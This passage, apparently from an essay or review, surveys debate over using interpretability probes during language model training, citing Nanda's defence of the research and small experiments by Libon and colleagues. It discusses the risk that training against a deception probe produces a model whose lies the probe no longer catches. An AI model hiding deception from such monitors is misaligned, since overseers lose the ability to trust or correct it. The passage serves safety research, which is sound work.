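Other researchers distinguish between studying the technique and using it. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that the technique could be very helpful for safety and that not researching it would be a clear mistake. Nanda doesn't know whether using it on the most capable models would do more good than harm, but sees no imminent risk because it would be hard to fit into current training systems. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with Mowshowitz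 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in opposing the straightforward version for language models, but defends the wider research programme because the human brain seems to do something similar. People feel rewarded when they believe that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must respond to activity inside the brain's model of the world.

The experiments weaken the case for an absolute rule, but they don't address the critics' main worry, which is a model whose lies no one has yet found. Libon and colleagues trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for 30 to 50 steps, on concepts for which labelled examples were easy to get, whereas refitting a deception probe requires examples of known lies. Until someone tests the case that worries the critics, it would be prudent to avoid backpropagating through the probe's score and to assume that any probe used in training no longer counts as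 independent evidence about the model.
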